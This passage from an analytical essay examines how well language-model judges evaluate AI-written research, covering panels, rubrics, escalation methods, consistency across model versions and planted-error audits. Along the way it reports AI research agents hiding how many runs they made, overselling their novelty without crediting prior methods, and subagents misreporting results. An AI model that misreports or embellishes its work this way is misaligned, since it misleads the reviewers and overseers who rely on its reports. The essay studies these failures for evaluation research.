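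Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". This makes the problem hard for a text-only judge to catch, because it can't find out how many runs the agent made. The judge has a better chance of catching the other problem they describe, that the models oversold the novelty of their methods. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen SDPO in training, built its method on SDPO without mentioning it. A judge that knows SDPO might recognise it from the description.

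### Faults that a reader can see

Other evidence suggests that the text can be enough to reject a paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when tabular data has drifted from the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, along with $3,000 in model use and credits for GPU time. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

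The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, a lack of new ideas and nearly impenetrable writing. In the paper on data drift, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and found that none worked. It then concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

However, the agents had not made up their results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no experiments that the agents had hidden or misrepresented to make their conclusions more compelling. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when test results contradicted them. Subagents (helpers that the main agent launched) misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

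The flaws in these papers were visible in the text, and a text-only judge found many of them. This judge, a subagent, saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the authors' main objections, including the objection to drawing a general conclusion from a few failed signals. But it was milder than the authors, mostly giving a "weak reject", and it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts.

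Two papers are very little evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written them. They point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the AI reviewers may have recognised poor work or may simply reject everything. The study suggests that the evidence missing from a paper's text matters more for clearing the paper than for rejecting it, because Kirgis and colleagues could reject these papers by reading them but needed the logs to establish that the experiments were honest.

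### Checking records and citations instead of giving verdicts

People who accept the identical-text argument can still want models to help with review. Models would check whether results reproduce and whether citations are accurate, and people would judge the paper. You, Cao and Gurevych similarly call for "verification-first" AI.

To check the example paper, a model would look for the 91.4% figure in the logs, count the training runs and compare the code with the described method. It would also rerun the saved networks on the 2,000 images, and find and read the cited paper. Its report would mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unchecked, and cite the evidence. An editor can follow up on individual findings in such a report, which is hard to do with a soundness score of 7 out of 10.

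This kind of checking is becoming practical. The agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark took 1,943 hours to produce 135 submissions, which took 63 hours to grade, or about 28 minutes each. Kirgis and colleagues note that models now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. Citation checks should take even less time, and human reviewers need the help, since they have accepted NeurIPS papers with invented references.

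One difficulty with this proposal is that generators often don't supply the records. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, even though these were requested in the task description.

Logs are also text, so an agent that invents a result can invent a log to match, and the identical-text argument then applies to any judge that only reads the log. Forging code, timestamps and outputs that all agree with each other is harder than typing one number into a table, but only an independent rerun avoids the problem. Reruns can take a lot of compute, and repeating one agent's work in Epoch AI's test could take up to 3,000 GPU-hours.

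Research can also pass every check and still not be worth publishing. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a script to reproduce all its results, but the reviewers rejected its papers. Someone still has to judge whether the experiments answer the research question.

### The reply that human reviewers rarely rerun experiments either

Defenders of model judges can reply that the same objection applies to human reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. Human reviewers rarely rerun experiments, and if a sound paper and an unsound one had identical text, they couldn't tell them apart any better than a model could. If a model reads more carefully than human reviewers do, it improves on current practice, even though a well-written fabricated paper would get past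 both.

The reply is correct about the argument, which applies whether the judge is a person or a model. It is less convincing as a reason to rely on text-only review for AI-generated research, because the value of a favourable review depends on how common integrity failures are among the papers reviewed. The table shows how many bad papers would remain among those passed by a hypothetical text-only judge that catches 60% of papers with such failures and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

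| Submissions with an integrity failure | Share of passed papers with a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% (hypothetical) | 2% |
| 27% (GPT-6-Astra's papers in *Into the Unknown*) | 14% |
| 84% (all nine agents' papers) | 71% |

The judge is equally skilled in all three rows, but it would be quite useful in the first and nearly useless in the last. Text-only review could therefore become more defensible as generators improve. Nobody knows which row is closest to human research, because Lee and colleagues did not run the same check on any human-written papers. Many might fail it, if only because their authors kept poor records.

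## The view that panels and rubrics can make model judges dependable

People who favour panels and rubrics accept that a single judge makes too many mistakes to rely on, but they think better design can make up for its errors.

Suppose nine judges read every paper and their errors are independent. Each is as good as the hypothetical text-only judge, which catches 60% of the papers with an integrity failure and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If an editor holds back any paper that three or more judges flag, the panel catches 97.5% of the papers with a failure and wrongly flags 5.3% of the others. At the failure rate that Lee and colleagues found, the share of passed papers with a failure drops from 71% with one judge to about 13% with the panel.

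### Why a majority can beat its members

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1.

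For n judges, that probability is the sum of

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k judges are right. With nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, the terms for five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are

0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1556 + 0.0404 ≈ 0.901

If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. With three such judges the figure is 78%, and with 25 it is 98%. But voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. If nine independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time.

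Judges that never see each other's votes can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Panel designers therefore pick models from different companies, hoping that different training leads to different mistakes.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues introduced panels of smaller models from different families. They compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, each judge saw a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows chance-corrected agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement).

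| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every set and cost less than a seventh as much. But GPT-4 was a poor judge for this task, and telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Beating GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that the panel is better than the best single judge. The panel was ahead of its own best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two sets and behind by 0.006 on the third.

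The results still give a practical reason to use a panel. The best single judge changed from one question set to another, so someone choosing a judge may not know in advance which will do best. The panel was first or a close second each time. It also matched the chatbot ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, more closely than any single judge did (a correlation of 0.917, against 0.883 for the best single judges). On one set of multi-step questions, every model that also served as a judge scored itself higher than the other judges did, and pooling the votes reduced the effect of this bias.

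None of this involved research papers. In most of the tests, the judges had a reference answer, which new research does not have. Verga and colleagues left mathematics and reasoning to later work.

### Replacing one broad question with many narrow ones

Asking "is this good research?" leaves the judge to decide what counts and how much. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a paper about training models with rubrics, puts the problem in a formula. When a judge compares two texts as wholes, the gap between them is

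α Δ + Z

where Δ is the difference on the criterion of interest, α is the weight of that criterion and Z is the contribution of everything else. Suppose soundness has a weight of 0.4, and novelty and clarity have 0.3 each. Paper A is 2 points sounder than paper B, but 1.5 points behind on novelty and on clarity. The gap is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the judge prefers the less sound paper. If the judge compares soundness alone, Z drops out and A wins. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) presents this analysis as informal, and it works only if B's polish doesn't also affect the judge's answer about soundness.

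Yes-or-no items narrow the question further. According to *AutoChecklist* (2026), they avoid both subjective number scales and the bias towards whichever answer comes first in a comparison. For a paper on averaging neural networks, a rubric could include items on whether the variance formula follows from the stated assumptions, whether the abstract and the table report the same accuracy, and whether the paper reports more than one training run. An author who receives a "no" can look up the passage and contest the answer.

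Early results with checklists were encouraging. In *Check-Eval*, Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) had a language model write a checklist and apply it to a text. The results correlated better with human ratings than those of two earlier methods, G-Eval and GPTScore. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced free scoring on a few broad dimensions with a checklist for each question, fixed before grading began. Different model judges then scored much more consistently, with the correlation between their scores rising from 0.35 to 0.82. This does not show that they became more accurate, because they had not yet been compared with human experts.

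A rubric also lets an expert set the standard before any judge sees the work. For *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate published research, engineers wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors, which took many tens of hours per paper. The judge then grades every item separately, using the relevant files.

Lee and colleagues used the same idea for research that nobody had done yet. Scientists later read some of the AI-written papers without knowing which agent wrote them, and made 41 judgments about whether the papers had met their goals. The rubric-based verdicts matched all 41. This is good evidence that a rubric can capture an expert's standard, though the judge also had the code and logs. No submission in the benchmark met its scientist's full standard, so the match is stronger evidence that the judge can recognise failure than that it can recognise success.

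*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which also concerns AI-written papers, found in preliminary experiments that a plain model judge separated good papers from bad ones poorly and that a judge with a rubric did better. A model drafted those rubrics from the human-written papers that the AI systems were trying to reconstruct, but an agent doing new research has no original paper from which to draft a rubric.

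Designers can combine rubrics with panels. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on software specifications, a single model judgment on a rubric item agreed with one human reviewer 91.3% of the time and with another 88.5% of the time. Taking the majority of nine judgments raised these rates to 92.4% and 89.7%. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes a similar combination for journals. Three models score a manuscript from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and it goes to human reviewers if the overall mean is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2. The proposal has no pilot results yet.

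### Passing uncertain cases to someone else

A judge that is wrong 20% of the time would be much more useful if it knew which cases it was likely to get wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that accepts a model's verdict only when its confidence is high enough. Their judges choose the better of two answers, and the method has four steps:

1. People choose between the answers in a sample of pairs, called the calibration set. The main tests used 500 pairs.
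2. The judge chooses too, and the method estimates how likely people are to agree. In the full version, it prompts the model five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's choices, and averages the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree.
3. The method starts from a very high confidence threshold and lowers it for as long as a cautious estimate of the disagreement with people stays within the chosen limit.
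4. On new pairs, a cheap model gives a verdict if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict.

A person could then decide the remaining pairs, although Jung and colleagues did not test that last handover.

The guarantee is that

P(the judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

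where λ is the threshold and α is the disagreement that the user will tolerate. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because an unlucky calibration set can mislead. The estimate in step 3 allows for that luck. If the judge disagreed with people on 8 of 100 calibration pairs, the observed rate would be 8%, but with δ = 0.1 the cautious estimate is about 13%. The threshold would therefore fail a 10% limit.

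On Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it judged all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the method gave verdicts on 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the guaranteed 90%. The pairs it left unjudged also tended to be harder for people. In a test with a 90% target, human annotators agreed with each other 82% of the time on those pairs and 90% of the time on the others.

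The method guarantees agreement with people, but people can be wrong. If the people who label a calibration set of papers read only the text, they will miss some invented experiments, and a judge that misses the same ones can still fully meet the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all the cases the judge accepts, so the judge may do much worse on fabricated papers than on genuine ones.

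The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested the method without this assumption by calibrating it on some chatbots' answers and using it to judge other chatbots' answers. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but at a 90% target it judged only 32% of the pairs. New research agents could differ from earlier ones more than chatbots differ from each other, so anyone using the method on AI-written papers would need fresh human labels as the agents change.

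### Training a reviewer on sound criticisms

Another approach is to change how the judge is trained. Earlier developers often trained AI reviewers to imitate human reviews, which include weak and mistaken criticisms. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model on individual criticisms that were both sound and substantive. A criticism is sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold.

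People wrote 62% of the 23,215 criticisms collected on 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023, and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 labelled only 27% of the criticisms as both sound and substantive. GPT-5.2 had written 73% of these, perhaps because its criticisms were better or because GPT-5.4 favours a related model. As a check, three experts labelled 226 criticisms. Their labels correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.62 and with each other's at 0.60, so GPT-5.4 was about as good a labeller as another expert, though the experts themselves often disagreed.

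The training started from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. It first learned to reproduce the good criticisms and then practised writing its own, with a reward that combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of its criticisms that are sound and substantive.
- Recall is the share of the known good criticisms of that paper that it also makes.

The reward is the F1 score of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Removing the recall part raised the model's precision to 65% but cut its recall to 10%. Removing the check on soundness left recall at 53% but cut precision to 13%.

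| Reviewer, on 100 test papers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 11.3% | 29.6% | 11.2 |

PaperCritic's gain over the untrained model is large, but its lead over the much larger models is less certain. The 95% interval for its lead over DeepSeek runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. GPT-5.4 also graded this test, but PaperCritic stayed ahead when Ryu and colleagues used a Google model as the grader. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's.

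The training also carried over to papers from *Nature*-family journals, where F1 rose from 22.7 to 58.7. PaperCritic therefore supports the idea that developers can teach a model to make fewer baseless criticisms. It is still a weak verifier, since more than half of its criticisms of the ICLR papers did not meet the standard and it missed about half of the known good criticisms. Claude Opus 5 missed only a quarter but raised more false alarms. PaperCritic also reads only the text, and its training excluded criticisms that cite other work.

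### What the case depends on

The case for panels and rubrics depends on judges that make different errors, rubric items that a judge can settle from the material it is given, and criteria that measure whether the research is sound.

Nine judges who each miss 40% of flawed papers can together catch 97.5% only if they tend to miss different papers. If the flaws in that 40% leave no sign in the text, all nine judges miss the same papers, and the panel can catch at most 60%. Models can also miss the same visible flaws. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the votes of nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent votes on simpler language tasks.

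Rubrics have a similar limit. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends items that a judge can assess without outside context. A text-only judge can assess "Do the abstract and the table agree?" this way, but not "Did the agent train five networks?" Dropping the second question makes the rubric easier to mark but omits the most important fact. If the question stays, the judge may guess unless it can answer "undetermined" or open the logs.

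A paper can also pass every rubric item and still be unsound if no item covers its flaw. Scientists who read AI-written papers for Lee and colleagues named 133 major weaknesses, and the rubrics covered 94% of them. On the covered weaknesses, the judge's verdict matched the scientist's 83% of the time. For 73 comments on scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 75%, and the verdicts matched 64% of the time.

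## What a judge's verdicts should be checked against

The three views rest on different standards for checking a judge's verdict. A study can compare the verdict with the judge's earlier verdict on the same work, human verdicts, another model's verdict, or known errors in the work. A judge can do well by one standard and badly by another.

### The judge's own earlier verdict

In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%. But the ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

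Requiring identical scores on all ten runs is a strict test. If a model gives its usual score on 94.5% of runs, all ten will match for only about 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57), close to the 56.5% that Voss treats as a failure. Some models' scores vary much more than others'. When *Style over Substance?* (2026) reviewed ten papers ten times each, the scores for a paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 and 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

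Judges of AI-written research also differ in how consistently they grade the same work. When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-6-Astra on 52 submissions, it gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7% of the same submissions. The gradings agreed perfectly on the later pass-or-fail decisions, partly because the submissions kept failing.

Repeatability limits how accurate a judge can be. When two runs of the same judge on the same paper give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a judge whose runs disagree on 20% of papers gets at least 10% of its verdicts wrong.

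A judge can be highly repeatable without being valid. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers on three sets of paired chatbot answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. To test for position bias, they showed each judge every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would favour each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was off by 19 percentage points, yet it had the highest repeatability in the study, at 0.992 out of 1. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, it chose correctly 64.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Rerunning a judge averages out random variation in its verdicts but does not remove a consistent bias.

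Models can also be consistent in how they rate research papers and still disagree with each other. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six models rate the same 150 ICLR papers. The two most consistent, a model called Jev and Anthropic's Sonnet, changed their rating between two reviews in only 5% and 6% of cases. But Jev rated at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Sonnet rated at most 17% that high, so they must have disagreed on at least 63% of the papers.

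*APRES* (2026) found that committees of model reviewers agree with each other more often than human committees do, and concluded that models give a "more reliable and less random signal of paper quality". This higher agreement supports "less random", but it doesn't show that the signal is about quality. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. They add that some variation can be useful when errors are unavoidable, since it stops reviewers from rejecting the same kind of paper every time.

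### The same judge after an update

Companies replace their models within months, and the replacement may judge very differently. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave 20 models the text of papers submitted to ICLR 2027, before the conference had made its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 mean acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, while Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, accepted 10%. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of a set of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15% of the same 60 papers. In both comparisons, no paper moved from rejection to acceptance.

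Random variation can't explain this. When Guo reran each of these four models on a set of 24 papers, the verdict switched between accept and reject on one to five papers per model. Telling the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers did not help. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of that set, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. OpenAI's models were steadier, and none accepted more than 29%.

The two Opus versions agreed better on which papers were stronger. Guo also asked each model where a paper ranked among all submissions, and on 57 papers their rankings had a correlation of 0.73. When each version accepted its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their own ratings. A conference could therefore keep using a model's ranking after an update, but it would have to reset its acceptance threshold. This also matters for research on judges, because an acceptance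 rate measured with one version is a poor guide to the next version's rate.

### Human verdicts

Many studies score AI reviewers by how often they match conference decisions, but a second human committee would often have decided differently. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and again in 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. In 2014, both committees accepted 22 of 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

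*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, which covered 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%), and when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. The agreements include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews. Without these, the committees agreed on 73% of papers, which matches the human benchmark used for The AI Scientist's reviewer.

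Most of these disagreements seem to have had little to do with soundness. The organisers asked senior committee members about the disputed papers and received answers on 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless it had a "fatal flaw", and it rejected only four for that reason.

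Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for how harsh each reviewer is, half of the variation in review scores comes from opinions that a paper's other reviewers don't share. A judge that identified every unsound paper would therefore still disagree with many conference decisions.

This noise also limits how closely any judge's scores can track human scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) analysed 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions with about four reviewers each. It estimated that 66.3% of the variation in average ratings reflects judgments the reviewers share. A judge that predicted this shared part perfectly would have an expected correlation of only √0.663 ≈ 0.81 with the average rating. The limit rises to 0.95 in a sample chosen to include more very good and very bad papers, so correlations from differently chosen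 samples aren't comparable.

Matching a single human reviewer is much easier. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings reached 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a single human, although the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. A model that beats a person on this measure is good at predicting what reviewers like.

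Models may also have memorised past decisions. Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone, and it was right in all 27 cases where it named a first author. Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 decided papers while reviewing them. It accepted all 11, including three that ICLR had rejected, although its usual acceptance rates predicted about five acceptances. Guo therefore registered his predictions for ICLR 2027 before the decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

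### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both accept most papers will often agree even if neither has read them. Cohen's kappa discounts this agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each accept 80% of papers at random, they both accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

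In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a model wrote meta-reviews for ICLR 2025 papers, and its decisions matched the conference's on 72.6% of 230 papers. The model was much stricter than the conference, accepting 44 papers compared with ICLR's 107. The table compares this result with the NeurIPS experiments, using kappas calculated from the published counts.

| Comparison | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
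|---|---|---|---|
| Two NeurIPS 2014 committees | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
| Two NeurIPS 2021 committees | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |
| The same, without withdrawn papers | 73% | 61% | 0.31 |
| Model meta-reviews and ICLR 2025 decisions | 73% | 52% | 0.43 |

The last two rows have the same observed agreement, but the model's kappa is higher because ICLR accepted nearly half of the papers in its sample, which makes chance agreement less likely. Kappa doesn't measure whether the human decisions were right.

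Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are. On MT-Bench, which compares judges' choices between two chatbot answers with people's preferences, every judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 points below its percentage agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, because at the rate of one third that Norman and colleagues give for MT-Bench, 84.9% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.77. Their percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties, and the kappas probably include them, which would account for much of the difference.

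Their results also show that a judge's agreement with people can be a poor measure of whether its verdicts are correct. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people almost equally, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.49. On JudgeBench, which tests whether the judge picks the correct answer, Llama scored 0.28 and Opus 0.88.

### Another model's verdict

Using one model to grade another is inexpensive, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models make. Suppose two judges are each right about 70% of papers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of papers (0.7² + 0.3²). If they are wrong about the same papers, they agree on every paper, although neither is more accurate.

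*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 60 ICLR 2026 papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Li cites this paper when he objects to King and Worthington using GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews.

The models seem to share some preferences that people don't, although 60 papers are too few to be sure. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, compared with only 0.14 for people's scores. Less noise in the models' scores may explain part of the gap. But if models and people were measuring the same quality with different amounts of noise, the correlation between their scores should be about √(0.49 × 0.14) ≈ 0.26. GPT-5.1 reached 0.26, while Claude reached 0.12.

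Models don't always agree with each other, however. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the rank correlation between two models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the pair. Hamroun tested four models on published journal articles, and the share of articles for which a model recommended major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% to 100%. The same judge could look lenient or harsh depending on which of these models it was checked against.

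A model can still help with narrow questions, such as whether a review mentions a particular error, if people check a sample of its answers, as they did for the AAAI-26 system. A second model is a weaker check than people are. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol sort criticisms into categories, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with a kappa of 0.85, but both models come from OpenAI and could be making the same mistakes.

### Errors known to be present

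The most direct way to test whether a judge can verify research is to give it work with a known error. Researchers can plant the error, as Clanuwat did with contradictions, or use work whose code and logs have already revealed one. They can then check whether the judge found the error without relying on anyone's taste in research.

The test also needs sound work, to show how often a judge raises false alarms. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents at work so that 16 broke a rule and 16 followed it. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 records that followed the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but wrongly flagged 4 records. The samples are small and contain no research papers.

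Checking verdicts against known errors also has limits. In the example paper on averaging neural networks, a researcher could change the accuracy in the table from 91.4% to 94.1% and leave the abstract unchanged. A judge that notices the mismatch shows that it can compare two numbers, but not that it could detect a fabricated experiment. Real papers also contain errors that nobody has listed, so a judge's correct finding may be counted as a false positive.

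### When the score and the criticisms conflict

The score in a review can contradict the review's written criticisms. Guo cites *When Critiques Do Not Change Decisions* (2026), in which Mao, Zhang and colleagues report that a model reviewer can describe serious weaknesses and still give a score above the acceptance threshold. Jiang and colleagues saw the same conflict in reviews of fabricated papers. Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning frequently contradicted its score, so they used another model instead in one of their tests.

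Guo tested finding a paper's problems separately from deciding how much they matter. When Opus 4.6 reviewed 79 papers, it accepted 65% of them. Guo then removed the scores and recommendations from those reviews and asked the same model to rate each paper from the remaining text alone. This time it accepted only 28%.

Part of this conflict comes from what the reviews leave out. On a subset of 22 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% in its original reviews. It accepted 36% when it saw only the stripped reviews and 64% when it also saw the paper, so it was apparently giving papers credit for merits that its reviews didn't mention. The conflict was much smaller for Opus 5.5, which accepted 14% of the 79 papers in its own reviews and 7% from the stripped versions.

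Models also use so little of the rating scale that a serious criticism may barely change the score. Guo's 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. Even when models find the same problem, they can weigh it differently. Four models found the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of an award-winning paper, but rated it 4, 4, 3 and 2.

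Checking only the scores can therefore miss a judge that finds real errors and then ignores them. The criticisms are more useful for verification because each one can be checked against the paper. GPT-6.1 Sol checked them for 30 papers and found that the text supported 87% of the weaknesses listed by Opus 4.6 and 83% of those listed by Opus 5.5. The two versions' criticisms were about equally accurate, even though one version accepted far more papers than the other.

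## Which errors judges find from the text, and which need code, data or sources

A test with known errors can also show what judges need to find them, if text-only and tool-using judges review the same papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, with 357 errors in 30 recent papers. To count false alarms, they also had every system review clean copies of the papers, which the AAAI-26 test did not do.

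### How the errors were planted

Half of the papers are in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and all appeared after the models' training data ended. Zubeldia and colleagues used a language model to write errors into three copies of each paper. Each copy contained one error of each of four types. Across the three copies, each type appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form.

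- Citation errors misstate what a cited paper found. In a subtle case, a cited rate of 14.3% became 16.5%. In a blatant one, an upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons became a lower limit.
- Numerical errors make the paper's numbers disagree. One paper reported a 200-fold speed-up, from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the edit changed the 4 to a 6.
- Mathematical errors alter a formula, for example by replacing a sum with a product.
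- General errors range from a typo ("affect" for "effect") to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper.

Twelve systems reviewed the copies. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked without tools, once with a one-sentence request and once with long instructions. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, received the same two prompts but could also run Python and download papers. Three more were reviewers that other groups had released. The last was the team's own system, Skepthical, which always tests key equations with computer algebra, recalculates numbers in Python, and downloads cited papers to compare them with the claims.

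Three models from different companies then decided by majority vote whether each review had caught each error. A person checked these decisions for only one paper, but matching a review against a known error is easy, and all three models agreed 93.5% of the time.

### Detection with and without tools

The table shows the percentage of errors found by the main systems, all working from the long instructions.

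| Field | Reviewer | Tools | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | None | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
| | Claude Code | Optional | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| | Skepthical | Enforced | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
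| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | None | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 57.8 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 72.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 26.7 | 57.8 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 51.1 |
| | Claude Code | Optional | 60.0 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| | Skepthical | Enforced | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 |

Each figure for a single error type is based on about 45 errors, and many have a margin of error of 10 to 15 points either way.

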